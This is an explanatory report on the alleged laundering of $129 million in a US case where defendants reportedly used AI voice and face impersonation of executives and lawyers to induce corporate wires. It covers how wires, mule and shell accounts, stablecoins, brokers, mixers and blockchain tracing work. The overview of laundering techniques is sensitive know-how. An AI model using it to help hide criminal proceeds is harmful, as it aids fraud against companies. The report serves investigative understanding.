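# Money laundering in the $129 million AI impersonation fraud case (United States v. Soall, Hazan and Sheetrit)

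## The case and the basic terms of money laundering

*United States v. Soall, Hazan and Sheetrit* is a criminal case in the federal court in Manhattan. On November 5, 2026, the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced an indictment of Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. Prosecutors allege that the three men and others used AI to imitate the voices and faces of chief executives and lawyers to trick companies into wiring more than $129 million to bank accounts in nine countries. The group then allegedly converted the money into cryptocurrency to hide its source. Authorities in Spain and the United Kingdom arrested the three men between June and September 2026, and the United States has requested their extradition. No court has tried the charges, and the law presumes all three innocent.

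### What the public account rests on

The indictment contains the charges. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that hears the prosecutors' evidence in private, ordinarily without the defence taking part. It approves an indictment when it finds probable cause to believe that someone committed a crime, which is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a trial jury needs to convict. An indictment is therefore much better evidence of what the government thinks it can prove than of what happened.

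The Justice Department's press release *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the indictment, and reporters who read the indictment have added details. The release gives only the years of the alleged scheme, 2024 to 2026, while ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) gives the months, July 2024 to February 2026. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), adds that the defendants allegedly targeted thousands of companies.

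The news reports also contain errors. The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme* dates Soall's arrest to July and Hazan's to September, while the release gives June and August. Where the reports and the release conflict, the release is more reliable on what prosecutors allege, though not on whether the allegations are true.

So far the public has heard only the prosecution's side. Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, and its reporters could not tell whether Hazan had a lawyer. Hazan was convicted in 2008 of conspiracy to commit bank fraud, but that conviction does not establish anything about the present charges, and all three defendants are presumed innocent.

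### The alleged fraud

Prosecutors describe two impersonations, one after the other. The conspirators allegedly began by choosing an employee who could move company money, often someone in accounting. An email that seemed to come from the chief executive asked for help with a confidential transaction. A phone or video call followed, in which AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes face. The false executive then told the employee to contact a lawyer at a large international firm who was supposedly working on the same deal. The lawyer, also an impostor, told the employee how much to wire and to which account.

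*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a failed attempt. In October 2024, an employee of a large New York investment firm received a message, apparently from the chief executive, about a deal that required a nondisclosure agreement. The employee contacted the lawyer named in the instructions and authorised a transfer of $2.85 million. The firm's operations department stopped the payment at the last moment.

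The indictment alleges, according to ABC News, that the conspirators added the false lawyer to strengthen the employee's belief that the deal was real. A lawyer is also a more natural source of bank details than a chief executive, who can order an employee to keep a secret but would rarely dictate an account number over the phone. Lawyers routinely send payment instructions when closing a deal, so an account number from a lawyer looks normal even when the account is abroad and the employee has never heard of its holder.

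According to prosecutors, Soall mainly impersonated lawyers from the United Kingdom and kept a handwritten script with lines meant to stop employees from discussing the matter with colleagues. This secrecy also matters for the laundering, because if the employee tells nobody, the company doesn't know about its loss and won't ask a bank to hold the money. In the New York attempt, a second department saw the payment in time. Prosecutors allege that Hazan and Sheetrit mainly laundered the money that arrived.

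### "Super intelligence" in the release

In the release, prosecutors attribute the imitations to "super intelligence", or "SI". Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a blog summary, points out that the release never uses the term "artificial intelligence". Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains for Newsweek in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Readers could therefore mistake the phrase for a claim that the defendants had some extraordinary machine.

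The wording comes from a government rule on terminology. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House announced the same day (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). A week later, a Justice Department memo told employees to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in public communications and official records, and in court filings "when appropriate", according to a Reuters report (Goudsward, 2026, *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The release came out a month after the memo.

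News organisations have mostly changed the phrase back to "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026), a report for the cybersecurity outlet The Record, uses both terms throughout. ABC News made the same change when quoting a statement by the US Attorney, Jamie McDonald. The quoted sentence begins with "SI technology" in the release, which ABC replaced with "AI technology" just outside the quotation marks.

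In the release, prosecutors do not name the technology the defendants allegedly used or explain how the imitation of voices and faces worked. This gap matters little for tracing the money, because a bank handles a wire the same way whether a cloned voice or a human mimic prompted it.

### Proceeds, mules, shells and layers

Proceeds are money or property that someone obtains from a crime. In this case, they are the sums that the deceived companies allegedly wired. Money laundering means dealing with proceeds in ways the law forbids, most often to hide their source, ownership or control. Laundering of this kind requires an earlier crime. If a company had sent the same wires to pay a real bill, the recipient could lawfully have bought cryptocurrency with the money.

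Laundering is also a separate crime from fraud. A launderer need not have taken part in the fraud and may never speak to a victim. Prosecutors allege roughly this division of labour here, although they charge all three men with both fraud and laundering.

Anyone who wants to receive stolen money by wire needs a bank account, which has to be in someone's name. A money mule lets others move criminal money through his or her own account. Some mules know the money is criminal, while others believe they have found an easy job processing payments. A shell company, which is a registered company with little or no real business, can serve the same purpose, and a payment of several million dollars looks less strange in a company's account than in an individual's.

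It is unclear whether mules or shell companies held the receiving accounts, to which the victims wired their money. Prosecutors say in the release that conspirators controlled these accounts, and The Jerusalem Post adds that these were further conspirators whom prosecutors have not identified. Someone can control an account held in another name, so neither statement establishes whose names the banks had on file.

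Layering means moving money through several transactions so that its origin is harder to trace. In an unrelated case of layering through banks, a man named Shilkloper and his partners ran a fake brokerage that took more than $3 million from investors in the United States. According to the Justice Department, they laundered the money through a series of bank accounts in Ukraine, Georgia, Hungary, Israel, the Czech Republic and elsewhere. Even simple transfers can make money hard to trace, because investigators have to get records from each bank in turn, usually with the help of the authorities in that bank's country, and the money can move much faster than their requests.

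### Wires, blockchains and stablecoins

A bank wire is an order from one bank to another to credit a customer's account. The banks adjust the balances they hold with each other instead of moving cash, often through an intermediary bank when the payment crosses a border. Each bank keeps a record of the payment. Once the receiving bank has credited the account, the sender cannot simply cancel the payment.

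A cryptocurrency is a digital asset. A network of computers, rather than a bank, records who owns it. This record, called the blockchain, is a running list of transactions, and many computers hold copies of it. Anyone can read the list for bitcoin and most other large cryptocurrencies.

A wallet address does roughly the job of an account number. It is a string of letters and digits, and whoever holds the matching secret key can send on the cryptocurrency recorded there. Creating an address takes no identity document and hardly any time, so one person can easily have thousands of them. (Exchanges, the businesses that swap ordinary money for cryptocurrency, are another matter. Many of them have to check who their customers are.)

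A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. If someone converts $2.85 million into bitcoin, the holding could easily be worth a few hundred thousand dollars more or less a week later. In a dollar stablecoin, it should still be worth about $2.85 million, which makes it easier to divide among several people. The drawback for a criminal is that a company issues the coin, and some issuers can freeze the coins held at a particular address. The Associated Press, The Jerusalem Post and Greig all report that the alleged conspirators converted the money into cryptocurrency, but none of them names the cryptocurrency.

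A bank knows who its customers are and keeps their payments confidential, while a public blockchain shows every payment to everyone without attaching names. Layering is also possible on a blockchain, and it can be very quick. Fortune (2025) reported on a fraud in which an impostor used an email address with one altered letter to obtain cryptocurrency from a political donor. The funds allegedly passed through a series of other wallets within two hours. The extra transfers made recovery difficult, but the blockchain publicly recorded each one, and the FBI was able to trace and recover $40,300.

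### Placement, layering and integration

Textbooks usually divide money laundering into three stages. Placement brings criminal money into the financial system. Layering moves it through that system until its origin is hard to see. Integration returns it to the criminal in a form that looks legitimate, such as business profits or the proceeds of a house sale.

The three stages of money laundering make most sense for cash. A drug dealer who buys a house with banknotes will attract attention, and a large cash deposit invites questions from the bank. So the dealer might mix the notes with a restaurant's takings and deposit them a little at a time (placement), send the money through companies in several countries (layering), and receive it as a loan from one of those companies (integration). Placement is often the riskiest step, because somebody has to explain the cash.

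As prosecutors describe the Manhattan case, the money was never cash. It was in a victim company's bank account before the alleged fraud began, and it was still in the banking system when it reached the receiving account. The closest thing to "placement" was the victim's own payment, which looked legitimate on arrival because an established company had sent it and an authorised employee had approved it.

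A launderer of wire fraud proceeds therefore doesn't have to get cash into a bank, as a drug dealer does, but does have to deal with a victim who wants the money back. Unlike a drug buyer, a defrauded company calls its bank as soon as it understands what has happened, and the bank's records show exactly where the wire went. The account holder may have only days or hours before that call, so the most urgent task is to move the money out of the reach of banks that could freeze it, which is nearly the opposite of placement.

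The three stages can be kept by relabelling them. Placement could be the arrival of the wire, or it could be the purchase of cryptocurrency, because the money enters a new system at that point. Both readings are defensible, but an investigator cannot use either to decide where to look.

The idea of layering fits the case better. Buying cryptocurrency changes the form of the asset, and the bank's records stop at the purchase. To follow the money further, someone has to connect that purchase to a blockchain address instead of asking the next bank for its records.

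Integration is the hardest stage to find in the public account. According to the Associated Press story on ABC News, court documents describe the distribution of the cryptocurrency to the three men and others. The story includes nothing about where the money went after that. Few house sellers accept cryptocurrency, so a recipient who wanted to spend a large share would probably have had to convert it to ordinary money, most likely through an exchange and then a bank, and would at that point have faced the kind of questions that the drug dealer faces at the start.

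## July 2024 to February 2026: the payments and the accounts in nine countries

Prosecutors give exact figures for six of the losses they allege. They give each victim's location and line of business, but not its name.

| Victim company | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
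| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Sum of the six | $31,943,796 |

ABC News attributes these amounts to the indictment. They match to the dollar the amounts Bot Mutiny lists from the release, so a copying error is unlikely. The match doesn't confirm the losses, because the indictment and the release both come from the prosecution. Bank records could confirm the losses, but they usually become public only at a trial.

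The six losses make up about a quarter of the alleged total, and the remaining $97 million or so has no public breakdown. *3 Men Charged in Alleged $129M Scheme to Impersonate CEOs With Superintelligence* (McClallen, 2026), a Townhall report that closely follows the release, introduces the six with the word "including", and ABC News adds that there were other victims, but neither gives their number. The six losses average $5.3 million, and eighteen more of that size would roughly account for the remainder.

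Such a count would be unreliable because the losses vary so much. The UK company lost more than four times as much as the Rhode Island bank. A few very large losses would fit the published figures as well as dozens of smaller ones.

It is also unclear whether each amount was one wire or several. Prosecutors say the false lawyer directed the employee to one particular account, but an employee who had paid once could have received a second instruction.

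According to Bot Mutiny, prosecutors put the total at "more than $100 million" at the start of the release and "more than $129 million" further down, while McDonald puts it at "approximately $129 million". A sum slightly above $129 million would fit all three descriptions.

Losses of this size are unusual for this kind of fraud. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026), a blog post for the British technology adviser Steelwise, cites figures from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body. UK Finance put British losses to CEO fraud at £3.3 million in the first half of 2026, more than double the earlier figure. The one British company in the table allegedly lost more than twice that amount. However, the payments in this case ran from July 2024 to February 2026, which overlaps with that half-year by only two months, so the company's loss may fall outside it.

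### The stopped payment of October 2024

None of the six losses has a public date. The only payment with a public date is the $2.85 million transfer that the New York investment firm's operations department stopped in October 2024, about three months after the alleged scheme began.

The impostor asked for the nondisclosure agreement in the same message that introduced the deal. According to Edelson, prosecutors also allege that the conspirators sometimes sent messages through electronic signature services such as DocuSign before arranging a call. An employee who has signed a nondisclosure agreement has a reason to keep quiet even if the impostor later sounds unconvincing.

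Edelson doesn't explain what made the operations department suspicious. It could have been an unfamiliar payee, a missing document or a call to the real chief executive, so the episode is poor evidence that any particular check works. The deception fooled the employee it targeted but failed because the payment also had to get past people who had never spoken to the false lawyer.

It is not clear from Edelson's article whether the episode comes from the indictment. Either way, the $2.85 million should not be part of the $129 million, because prosecutors describe that total as money stolen and this payment did not go through.

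### How an international wire works

Suppose an employee of an Ohio manufacturer has fallen for a similar story and wants to send $3 million to an account in Lisbon. (The company and the payment are invented.)

The employee first instructs the company's bank to make the payment, usually through the bank's online system. The instruction contains the payee's name and account number, a code for the payee's bank, the amount and perhaps a short reason for the payment. Many companies require a second person to approve it. The bank checks that the instruction comes from an authorised user, that the account holds enough money and that the payee is not on a sanctions list.

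A payment induced by this kind of fraud passes all of those checks because the user is real, the password is correct and the company has the money. The bank can see that the payee is new and the amount unusually large, and it may call the company. But the employee who entered the payment believes the deal is real and will probably confirm the payment if the bank reaches them.

The Ohio bank then takes $3 million from the company's account and sends a payment message. Banks exchange most international messages through Swift, a network that carries instructions but no money. The message contains the names and account numbers of the payer and payee, and instructions for the next bank.

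The Ohio bank and the Lisbon bank probably hold no accounts with each other, so the money moves through a correspondent bank, which holds an account for another bank and makes payments on its behalf. For example, the Lisbon bank might keep a dollar account at a large bank in New York. The Ohio bank can pay the New York bank through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's transfer system. The Federal Reserve lowers the Ohio bank's balance by $3 million and raises the New York bank's by the same amount. The New York bank then adds $3 million to the Lisbon bank's dollar account and passes the payment message on.

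The New York bank sees both names and the amount, but neither the manufacturer nor the account holder in Lisbon is its customer. It can compare the names with sanctions lists and look for odd patterns, but it usually can't tell whether the manufacturer owes anybody $3 million.

In October 2026, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, warned about payments in which an overseas agent tells an American money-transfer company to pay another foreign business, according to *US warns of risks in overseas money transfers* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. Banks handling these payments may know little about the agent, the final recipient or the underlying deal. In the Manhattan case, the victims allegedly instructed the wires themselves, but a correspondent bank lacks much the same information about such payments.

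Finally, the Lisbon bank credits its customer's account, in dollars or after changing the money into euros. This bank knows the most about the recipient. It should have identity documents, a description of the customer's business and the account's history. If a small consultancy that normally receives a few thousand euros a month suddenly gets $3 million from Ohio, the bank has good reason to ask why. But it doesn't know what the employee in Ohio was told, and the account holder can produce a false contract.

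Checking the payee's name would not necessarily expose the fraud. American law generally lets a receiving bank rely on the account number when it doesn't know that the name and number belong to different people. Even if a bank compares them, an impostor can make them match by giving the account holder's real name and presenting that person or company as a party to the deal.

So the Ohio bank knows the payer and the Lisbon bank knows the payee, but neither bank knows the story behind the payment. The employee has heard that story and believes it is true.

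### When a wire becomes hard to reverse

A wire becomes harder to reverse at each stage. While the payment is waiting for approval inside the company, a colleague can stop it without anyone else's permission. Edelson's account of the New York firm could fit either this stage or a last-minute cancellation at the bank.

American law generally lets the company cancel the order after submitting it, as long as its bank has time to react before carrying it out. Once the bank has sent the payment on, the company needs the bank's agreement to cancel, and the bank needs the cooperation of the banks further along. A Fedwire payment is final between the two banks as soon as the Federal Reserve has processed it, so the Ohio bank can't take its $3 million back from the New York bank on its own.

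The next threshold comes when the Lisbon bank credits the receiving account. Its customer then has a claim to the money, and the bank may hesitate to take $3 million from that customer on a foreign bank's word. But the money is still in the account, and the bank or a court may be able to freeze it.

Once the account holder sends the money elsewhere or buys cryptocurrency with it, even a fully cooperative bank has little left to return. An international wire may arrive within minutes or take a few days, so a company that discovers the fraud a week later will often find that the money has already left the first account.

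The receiving accounts were allegedly in nine countries, including the United States. A wire within the United States can be simpler than an international one. If both banks use Fedwire, they need no correspondent bank, and the money can arrive within minutes.

### The nine countries

Bot Mutiny's summary of the release lists all nine countries where the wires allegedly went. Five are in the eurozone (Austria, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain), and the other four are China, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

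Some reports give shorter lists of countries. The Jerusalem Post names seven after the words "such as" and leaves out the United States and Greece. It is describing accounts "in other countries", which may explain why it omits the United States but not why it omits Greece. Greig mentions accounts across the United States, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and China, which covers every country on the longer list except Singapore. Neither report contradicts the list of nine.

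The United Kingdom is not on the list, although a British company had the largest itemised loss. Defendants live in two of the listed countries. McClallen reports that Soall lives in Marbella, Spain, and the United Kingdom, and that Sheetrit lives in Israel and the United Arab Emirates. This overlap is weak evidence, because prosecutors have not publicly tied either man to a particular account. Heaton writes that Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges, but does not name a source for the denial.

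Prosecutors have not explained why the accounts were in so many countries. Spreading payments can help a fraudster avoid scrutiny, because a bank is more likely to ask questions if several unrelated companies send millions to the same new account. It also means that a freeze at one bank leaves the money at the others untouched. The reason could also be simpler, since people who need accounts at short notice may use whichever ones they can get.

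### Side by side or one after another

"Accounts in nine countries" could mean that different wires went to different countries, or that the same money passed through one country after another.

Suppose thieves steal $9 million. The money might arrive as nine wires of $1 million, each to an account in a different country. Or the whole $9 million might go to an account in one country and then move through accounts in the other eight, one after another. Someone could loosely describe either as moving $9 million through nine countries.

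The public documents support the reading that accounts in the nine countries received money directly from victims, rather than from one another. In McClallen's version of the release, the false lawyer tells the employee to wire money to "a particular bank account" that the conspirators control. Bot Mutiny reports that the wires went to the nine countries and that the money was converted into cryptocurrency after it arrived. Greig and The Jerusalem Post describe the same order of events. None of them reports a transfer between accounts in different countries among the nine.

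Heaton's wording shows how easily the two readings can be confused. He first writes that the money went to accounts in several places and was then converted, but near the end he writes that it went "through accounts in several countries". He gives no evidence of transfers between those accounts, so the second phrase is probably a loose version of the first.

*Indictment USA v. Habeeb Audu Alade Kazeem Sodiq et al*, from an unconnected business email fraud case, explicitly alleges onward transfers as a separate step from the victim's payment. According to the indictment, a restaurant chain based in Ohio received emails with false new bank details for one of its vendors and sent nearly $2 million to an account that Audu's co-conspirators controlled. Wire transfers to other bank accounts then quickly emptied that account, and some of those wires passed through the Southern District of New York.

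The public account of the Manhattan case includes only the victim's payment and the later conversion to cryptocurrency. The press release may have omitted bank transfers in between. For example, an account holder in Greece could have sent money to a second Greek account before anybody bought cryptocurrency. But no public evidence shows a chain of transfers through all nine countries, and it would be a mistake to present one as part of the charges.

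If each wire went to one account, an investigator may be able to learn from the receiving bank where the cryptocurrency purchase began. If the money passed through nine banks in turn, the investigator might need records from all nine to follow a single payment, and a missing record at any of them could prevent the investigator from tracing it further.

The route the money took also affects the total deposits. In the invented example, the deposits add up to $9 million if the payments ran side by side, but $81 million if the same money entered nine accounts in turn. This does not affect the $129 million figure, because prosecutors describe it as the victim companies' losses, not the sum of all deposits.

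### What prosecutors have not disclosed about the accounts

Prosecutors have withheld the names of the account holders and banks, and the number of accounts, although there must be at least nine because the accounts were in nine countries. They also have not said which country the money from any of the six losses went to. The Missouri hospital system's money, for example, could have gone to Slovakia or to another bank in the United States.

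How long the money stayed in each account is also undisclosed. This information would show how much time the banks had to intervene.

Prosecutors probably know some of these answers. They give the losses to the dollar, which suggests they have payment records, and a wire record normally includes the receiving bank and account number. They may know less about what happened to the money next, especially where they depend on foreign banks. They also have reasons to withhold details while extradition is pending and some alleged conspirators remain unidentified.

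### How criminals can obtain receiving accounts

Unrelated cases show some ways people can obtain accounts for criminal money, but they are not evidence of how anyone obtained the accounts in the Manhattan case.

One method is to put somebody else's name on the paperwork. *Investigation Goliath*, from the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), which prosecutes crimes against the European Union's budget, describes an example in a tax fraud case. The defendants allegedly set up layers of fake companies in France, Germany, Hungary and Sweden. They allegedly used people from Poland and Lithuania as straw directors and shareholders, who appeared in the company papers on behalf of whoever was really in charge. They also allegedly used invented identities, backed by forged documents, and opened bank accounts with a notary's help.

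A bank that checks such a company may find a valid registration and a director with a passport. If the director is a real person, both documents can be genuine. The claim that the director runs the business is false, but that is much harder to check from a bank branch.

The New York case of Chen and Zhang, which has no known connection with Soall, Hazan or Sheetrit, gives an idea of the possible scale. It allegedly involved about 140 bank accounts, 45 shell companies and $43 million. If all the accounts were in the companies' names, each company had about three on average. Opening several accounts per company would make sense for a launderer, because it saves the work of registering more companies and lets a company keep moving money if a bank closes one of its accounts.

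An even split of $43 million across 140 accounts is about $307,000 each. The smallest of the six itemised losses in the Manhattan case, the Rhode Island bank's $2,684,580, is nearly nine times that. An account that can receive a few hundred thousand dollars without attracting attention may not be able to receive several million, so the average is little help in estimating how many accounts a $129 million fraud would need. It may also mislead because a few of the 140 accounts could have received most of the money.

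## Conversion into cryptocurrency and how investigators trace it

Prosecutors allege that the conspirators converted the wired money into cryptocurrency to conceal its source, ownership and control, according to Bot Mutiny. They then allegedly distributed it to the three defendants and others, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News that cites court documents.

The words "source, ownership and control" closely follow the federal money laundering statute, so they reflect what prosecutors have to prove more than the laundering method. The US Department of Justice used a similar phrase in an unrelated New Hampshire case, in which the defendants allegedly diverted business payments to bank accounts, shell entities and cryptocurrency wallets.

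Prosecutors have not disclosed which cryptocurrency the conspirators allegedly bought, which exchange or broker sold it, or which wallets received it. It is also unclear how soon the purchases followed the wires and how much of the $129 million became cryptocurrency. Reporters refer to "the money" or "the funds," which could mean the whole sum or a large part of it.

It is unclear whether recipients got cryptocurrency in their own wallets or ordinary money after someone had sold the cryptocurrency, because the Associated Press's wording fits either possibility.

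Hazan allegedly boasted that he had laundered money since 1994, including more than $400 million in the previous three years. (Greig merges the two claims and reports $400 million since 1994.) The boast is weak evidence about the conversion in this case, because a professional launderer has reason to exaggerate to clients. Even if it were true, most of the money would have come from elsewhere, since $400 million is more than three times the total alleged here.

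### Exchanges, brokers and informal dealers

In official reports on money laundering, the people and businesses that sell cryptocurrency for money from bank accounts fall roughly into three groups: regulated exchanges, over-the-counter brokers and informal dealers. They differ mainly in how much they know about their customers and how much of that information they record.

A customer at a regulated exchange opens an account with identity documents, transfers money from a bank and buys cryptocurrency. The customer can leave the cryptocurrency at the exchange or withdraw it to an outside wallet. The exchange normally keeps the identity documents and records of the bank payment, the trade and the address that received any withdrawal. It usually logs the IP address of each login. An exchange's records can therefore link the customer's bank account to the outside wallet.

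Criminals still use regulated exchanges. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, describes a Canadian example in its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026). Suspected launderers of drug money bought ether, a cryptocurrency, at a regulated business. They swapped it for dollar stablecoins on services that did not check identities, then sent the stablecoins to wallets controlled by a shell import-export company. After more transfers, they sold the coins through brokers and regulated businesses. Reports from Canada's financial intelligence unit, which collects warnings about suspicious payments, helped police trace the money and identify the network.

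An exchange's identity records may also be complete but lead only to someone who lent or sold their identity. When European authorities took down the laundering service AudiA6, investigators identified more than 6,000 customer identity records linked to mule accounts, according to eucrim's *Takedown of Major Cryptocurrency Laundering Service “AudiA6”*.

An over-the-counter broker arranges trades privately instead of through an exchange's public list of offers. This has ordinary uses, such as when a fund wants $20 million of bitcoin and buying it all on an exchange might push up the price. A registered broker should check customers much as an exchange does and keep invoices and trading records. The broker's bank also has a record of the incoming money.

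FATF found that launderers commonly use brokers who aren't registered or who ignore the rules, often in countries with no controls on cryptocurrency businesses. Law360's *Crypto Broker Gets 13-Year Stretch For Laundering Drug Money* reports that in October 2026, a Manhattan federal judge sentenced a cryptocurrency broker from Colombia to more than 13 years in prison for laundering $14.5 million in Tether, the largest dollar stablecoin.

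Informal dealers are individuals who exchange money for cryptocurrency on privately agreed terms. They meet customers through acquaintances or on websites that introduce buyers to sellers. A dealer may keep no customer file, so the surviving evidence might be a bank statement, some phone messages and the dealer's memory.

A dealer named Mehta charged 10% to turn cryptocurrency into cash, according to the IRS's *Cryptocurrency money launderer pleads guilty to RICO conspiracy*. He worked for a group that had stolen bitcoin then worth $263 million from one victim. Cryptocurrency exchanges typically charge well under 1% on large trades, so his customers were probably paying for privacy as well as conversion.

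Most of the official evidence on brokers and dealers concerns people who want to exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. In the Manhattan case, the alleged conversion was from ordinary money into cryptocurrency. A broker who buys stablecoins from one client can sell them to another, so the same businesses may well handle both kinds of exchange, but there is less evidence of their use for converting ordinary money into cryptocurrency.

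Cryptocurrency kiosks do not fit the allegations well. These machines, often in convenience stores, sell cryptocurrency for cash. Money Laundering News (2025) reports that the Treasury's FinCEN unit issued a notice about their criminal use in August 2025. Someone with $3 million in a bank account would first have to withdraw it as cash, which would prompt questions that a wire would not.

The seller's country partly determines whether a conversion leaves a usable record. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers (oVASPs)* (2026) warns that criminals exploit gaps in the oversight of cryptocurrency businesses that operate across borders. Starr (2026) reports from the same study that only 46% of jurisdictions require a licence or registration for such activity regardless of where the business is based. Elsewhere, a business may be able to serve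 local customers from abroad without registering locally. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), summarising FATF's July 2026 update, reports some improvement since 2025 and says more countries have assessed their risks.

### How blockchain tracing works

Blockchain tracing starts with an address that investigators already connect to a crime. A victim may have paid it directly, or an exchange's records may show a withdrawal to it. Anyone can look up the address on the public ledger and see each transfer in and out, with the amount, the time and the address on the other side. Investigators repeat this for each new address to map where the cryptocurrency went.

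The map quickly becomes large, so investigators try to shrink it by grouping addresses that seem to have the same owner. In bitcoin, the main method relies on payments that draw on several addresses at once. If someone pays 5 bitcoin using 2 from one address and 3 from another, the payment needs the secret keys to both, so one person or business probably controls both.

A second method traces the change from a payment. Bitcoin software spends whole amounts it has received earlier, much like banknotes, and returns the difference to the payer, often at a new address. If investigators can tell which part of the payment was change, they can add the new address to the payer's group. This takes more guesswork because the ledger doesn't label change.

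Neither method works well for stablecoins, which mostly circulate on blockchains such as Ethereum and Tron. A stablecoin transfer normally comes from a single address, so investigators have no combined payments or change to analyse. They have to use other clues, such as one wallet paying the transaction fees of several others. If the alleged conspirators used stablecoins, the best-established way of grouping addresses would be of little use.

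Grouping produces a set of addresses with a common owner but doesn't identify that owner. Investigators usually get the name from a business that knows who its customers are, such as an exchange. Tracing companies keep large databases of addresses that belong to exchanges, so an investigator who sees cryptocurrency arrive at one of these addresses can ask the exchange which customer's account received it.

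An exchange's technical records can be more useful to investigators than the name on the account. A member of the group that employed Mehta opened an exchange account to hold nearly $30 million in stolen cryptocurrency but failed to hide his internet address, according to prosecutors cited by Fortune (2026). Investigators linked that address to a house he was renting in California, which they could not have done from the blockchain alone.

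FATF describes a similar discovery in India, where an exchange noticed customers who deposited Tether, sold it immediately, withdrew rupees and did nothing else with their accounts. On the ledger, these transfers would have looked like any other small sales, but some of the customers had logged in from the same device. The exchange reached 21 customers, and India's financial intelligence unit concluded that Indians working in scam centres, mainly in Cambodia and Myanmar, were sending wages home in this way.

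### Mixers, moves between blockchains and private ledgers

A mixing service, or mixer, pools cryptocurrency from many users and pays each user back from the pool. The ledger shows payments in and out, but not which ones belong together. Investigators can sometimes match them by amount and timing, particularly when a user deposits an unusual sum and withdraws it soon afterwards. When many users move similar amounts, investigators may end up with only a list of possible matches.

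People can also exchange a coin on one blockchain for a coin on another, which is called chain hopping. Each blockchain records only its own half of the exchange, so the investigator has to find the other half, either by checking the records of the service that made the swap or by looking for a transfer of a similar amount at about the same time. Criminals use mixers and chain hopping to move cryptocurrency across several blockchains within minutes, according to a summary of the latest threat assessment by Europol, the EU's police agency, on the website of the US FDIC's Office of Inspector General.

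A large number of transfers doesn't by itself prevent tracing. After North Korean hackers stole nearly $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025, they sent it through mixers, services that connect blockchains and more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets. Analysts could count those wallets because the transfers were public. The hackers mostly gained time, because analysts had to sort the wallets while the money kept moving.

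Some transfers never reach a blockchain. If two people have accounts at the same exchange and one pays the other, the exchange usually changes the two balances in its own books. An investigator reading the blockchain sees cryptocurrency enter the exchange and perhaps leave it later, with no sign that it changed hands inside. A regulated exchange can provide its record of the transfer, but FATF points out that an unregistered business may never have collected its customers' identities.

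Unregistered brokers pose a different problem for investigators than mixers do. Better software may eventually trace funds through a mixer, because blockchain data is public and permanent, but it cannot recover a customer's name that a broker never recorded.

### Evidence on the reliability of tracing

Grouping addresses can wrongly combine those of different owners. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues tested methods based on combined payments and on change. An early version of their change method merged Mt. Gox, then the leading bitcoin exchange, with the drug market Silk Road and several other services into one enormous group. The researchers noticed because they knew these were separate businesses. A similar error among unknown private wallets would be much harder to spot.

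The best-known court challenge to tracing software came in *United States v. Sterlingov*, a federal case in Washington about the bitcoin mixer Bitcoin Fog. Prosecutors used Reactor, a Chainalysis tracing program, to connect addresses to the mixer. Roman Sterlingov's lawyers argued that nobody had shown scientifically how often the program was wrong. At a hearing in 2023, a Chainalysis investigations chief testified that she was unaware of scientific evidence for its accuracy. The judge still admitted the evidence in 2024, and the jury convicted Sterlingov of running the mixer and laundering money.

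The ruling matters for prosecutors, but it does not establish how often the method is wrong. A judge who admits expert evidence decides only that the method is reliable enough for a jury to hear, and the defence can still challenge the results. The dispute also concerned bitcoin, where payments that combine funds from several addresses give investigators a fairly strong reason to group those addresses. A defendant in a stablecoin case could reasonably argue that the ruling covers less of the analysis.

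Tracing companies also differ in how they categorize addresses, which makes their results difficult to compare, according to FATF. FATF tried to measure how much cryptocurrency people send directly to each other without an exchange or other business, but it could not give a definitive figure because the companies' data differed so much.

Statistics on criminal cryptocurrency generally warrant caution. Chainalysis estimates that criminal transactions came to $154 billion in 2025 and that stablecoins made up 84% of them, and FATF repeats these figures. The estimate can include only wallets that someone has already linked to crime, so it misses unidentified criminals, and it may include some mislabeled wallets. It is still decent evidence that stablecoins are now common in laundering, but it doesn't show which cryptocurrency the defendants allegedly used.

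A tracing result is more trustworthy when a different kind of evidence confirms it. The software's error rate matters a great deal if its attribution of a wallet to a suspect is the only evidence, but hardly matters if police then find the wallet's secret key on the suspect's phone.

### An invented example: $3 million in three parts

Suppose the Ohio manufacturer's $3 million has reached the account in Lisbon, which is held by a small company. (This example, including the fees, is still invented and does not describe how anyone moved money in the Manhattan case.) On the same day, the company pays $1 million each to a regulated exchange, a registered broker and an informal dealer. After fees, the exchange supplies 998,000 dollar stablecoins, the broker 990,000 and the dealer 970,000.

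| Step | Who holds the record | How American investigators could get it |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million arrives | Lisbon bank | Treaty request to Portugal, or a subpoena to the bank |
| Three payments leave | Lisbon bank | The same request |
| Exchange sells 998,000 coins | Exchange | Subpoena if it is in the United States, otherwise usually a treaty request |
| Broker sells 990,000 coins | Broker and broker's bank | Subpoena or treaty request to each |
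| Dealer sells 970,000 coins | Dealer's bank, perhaps dealer's phone | Subpoena or treaty request to the bank, search warrant for the phone |
| Coins move between wallets | Public blockchain | None needed |

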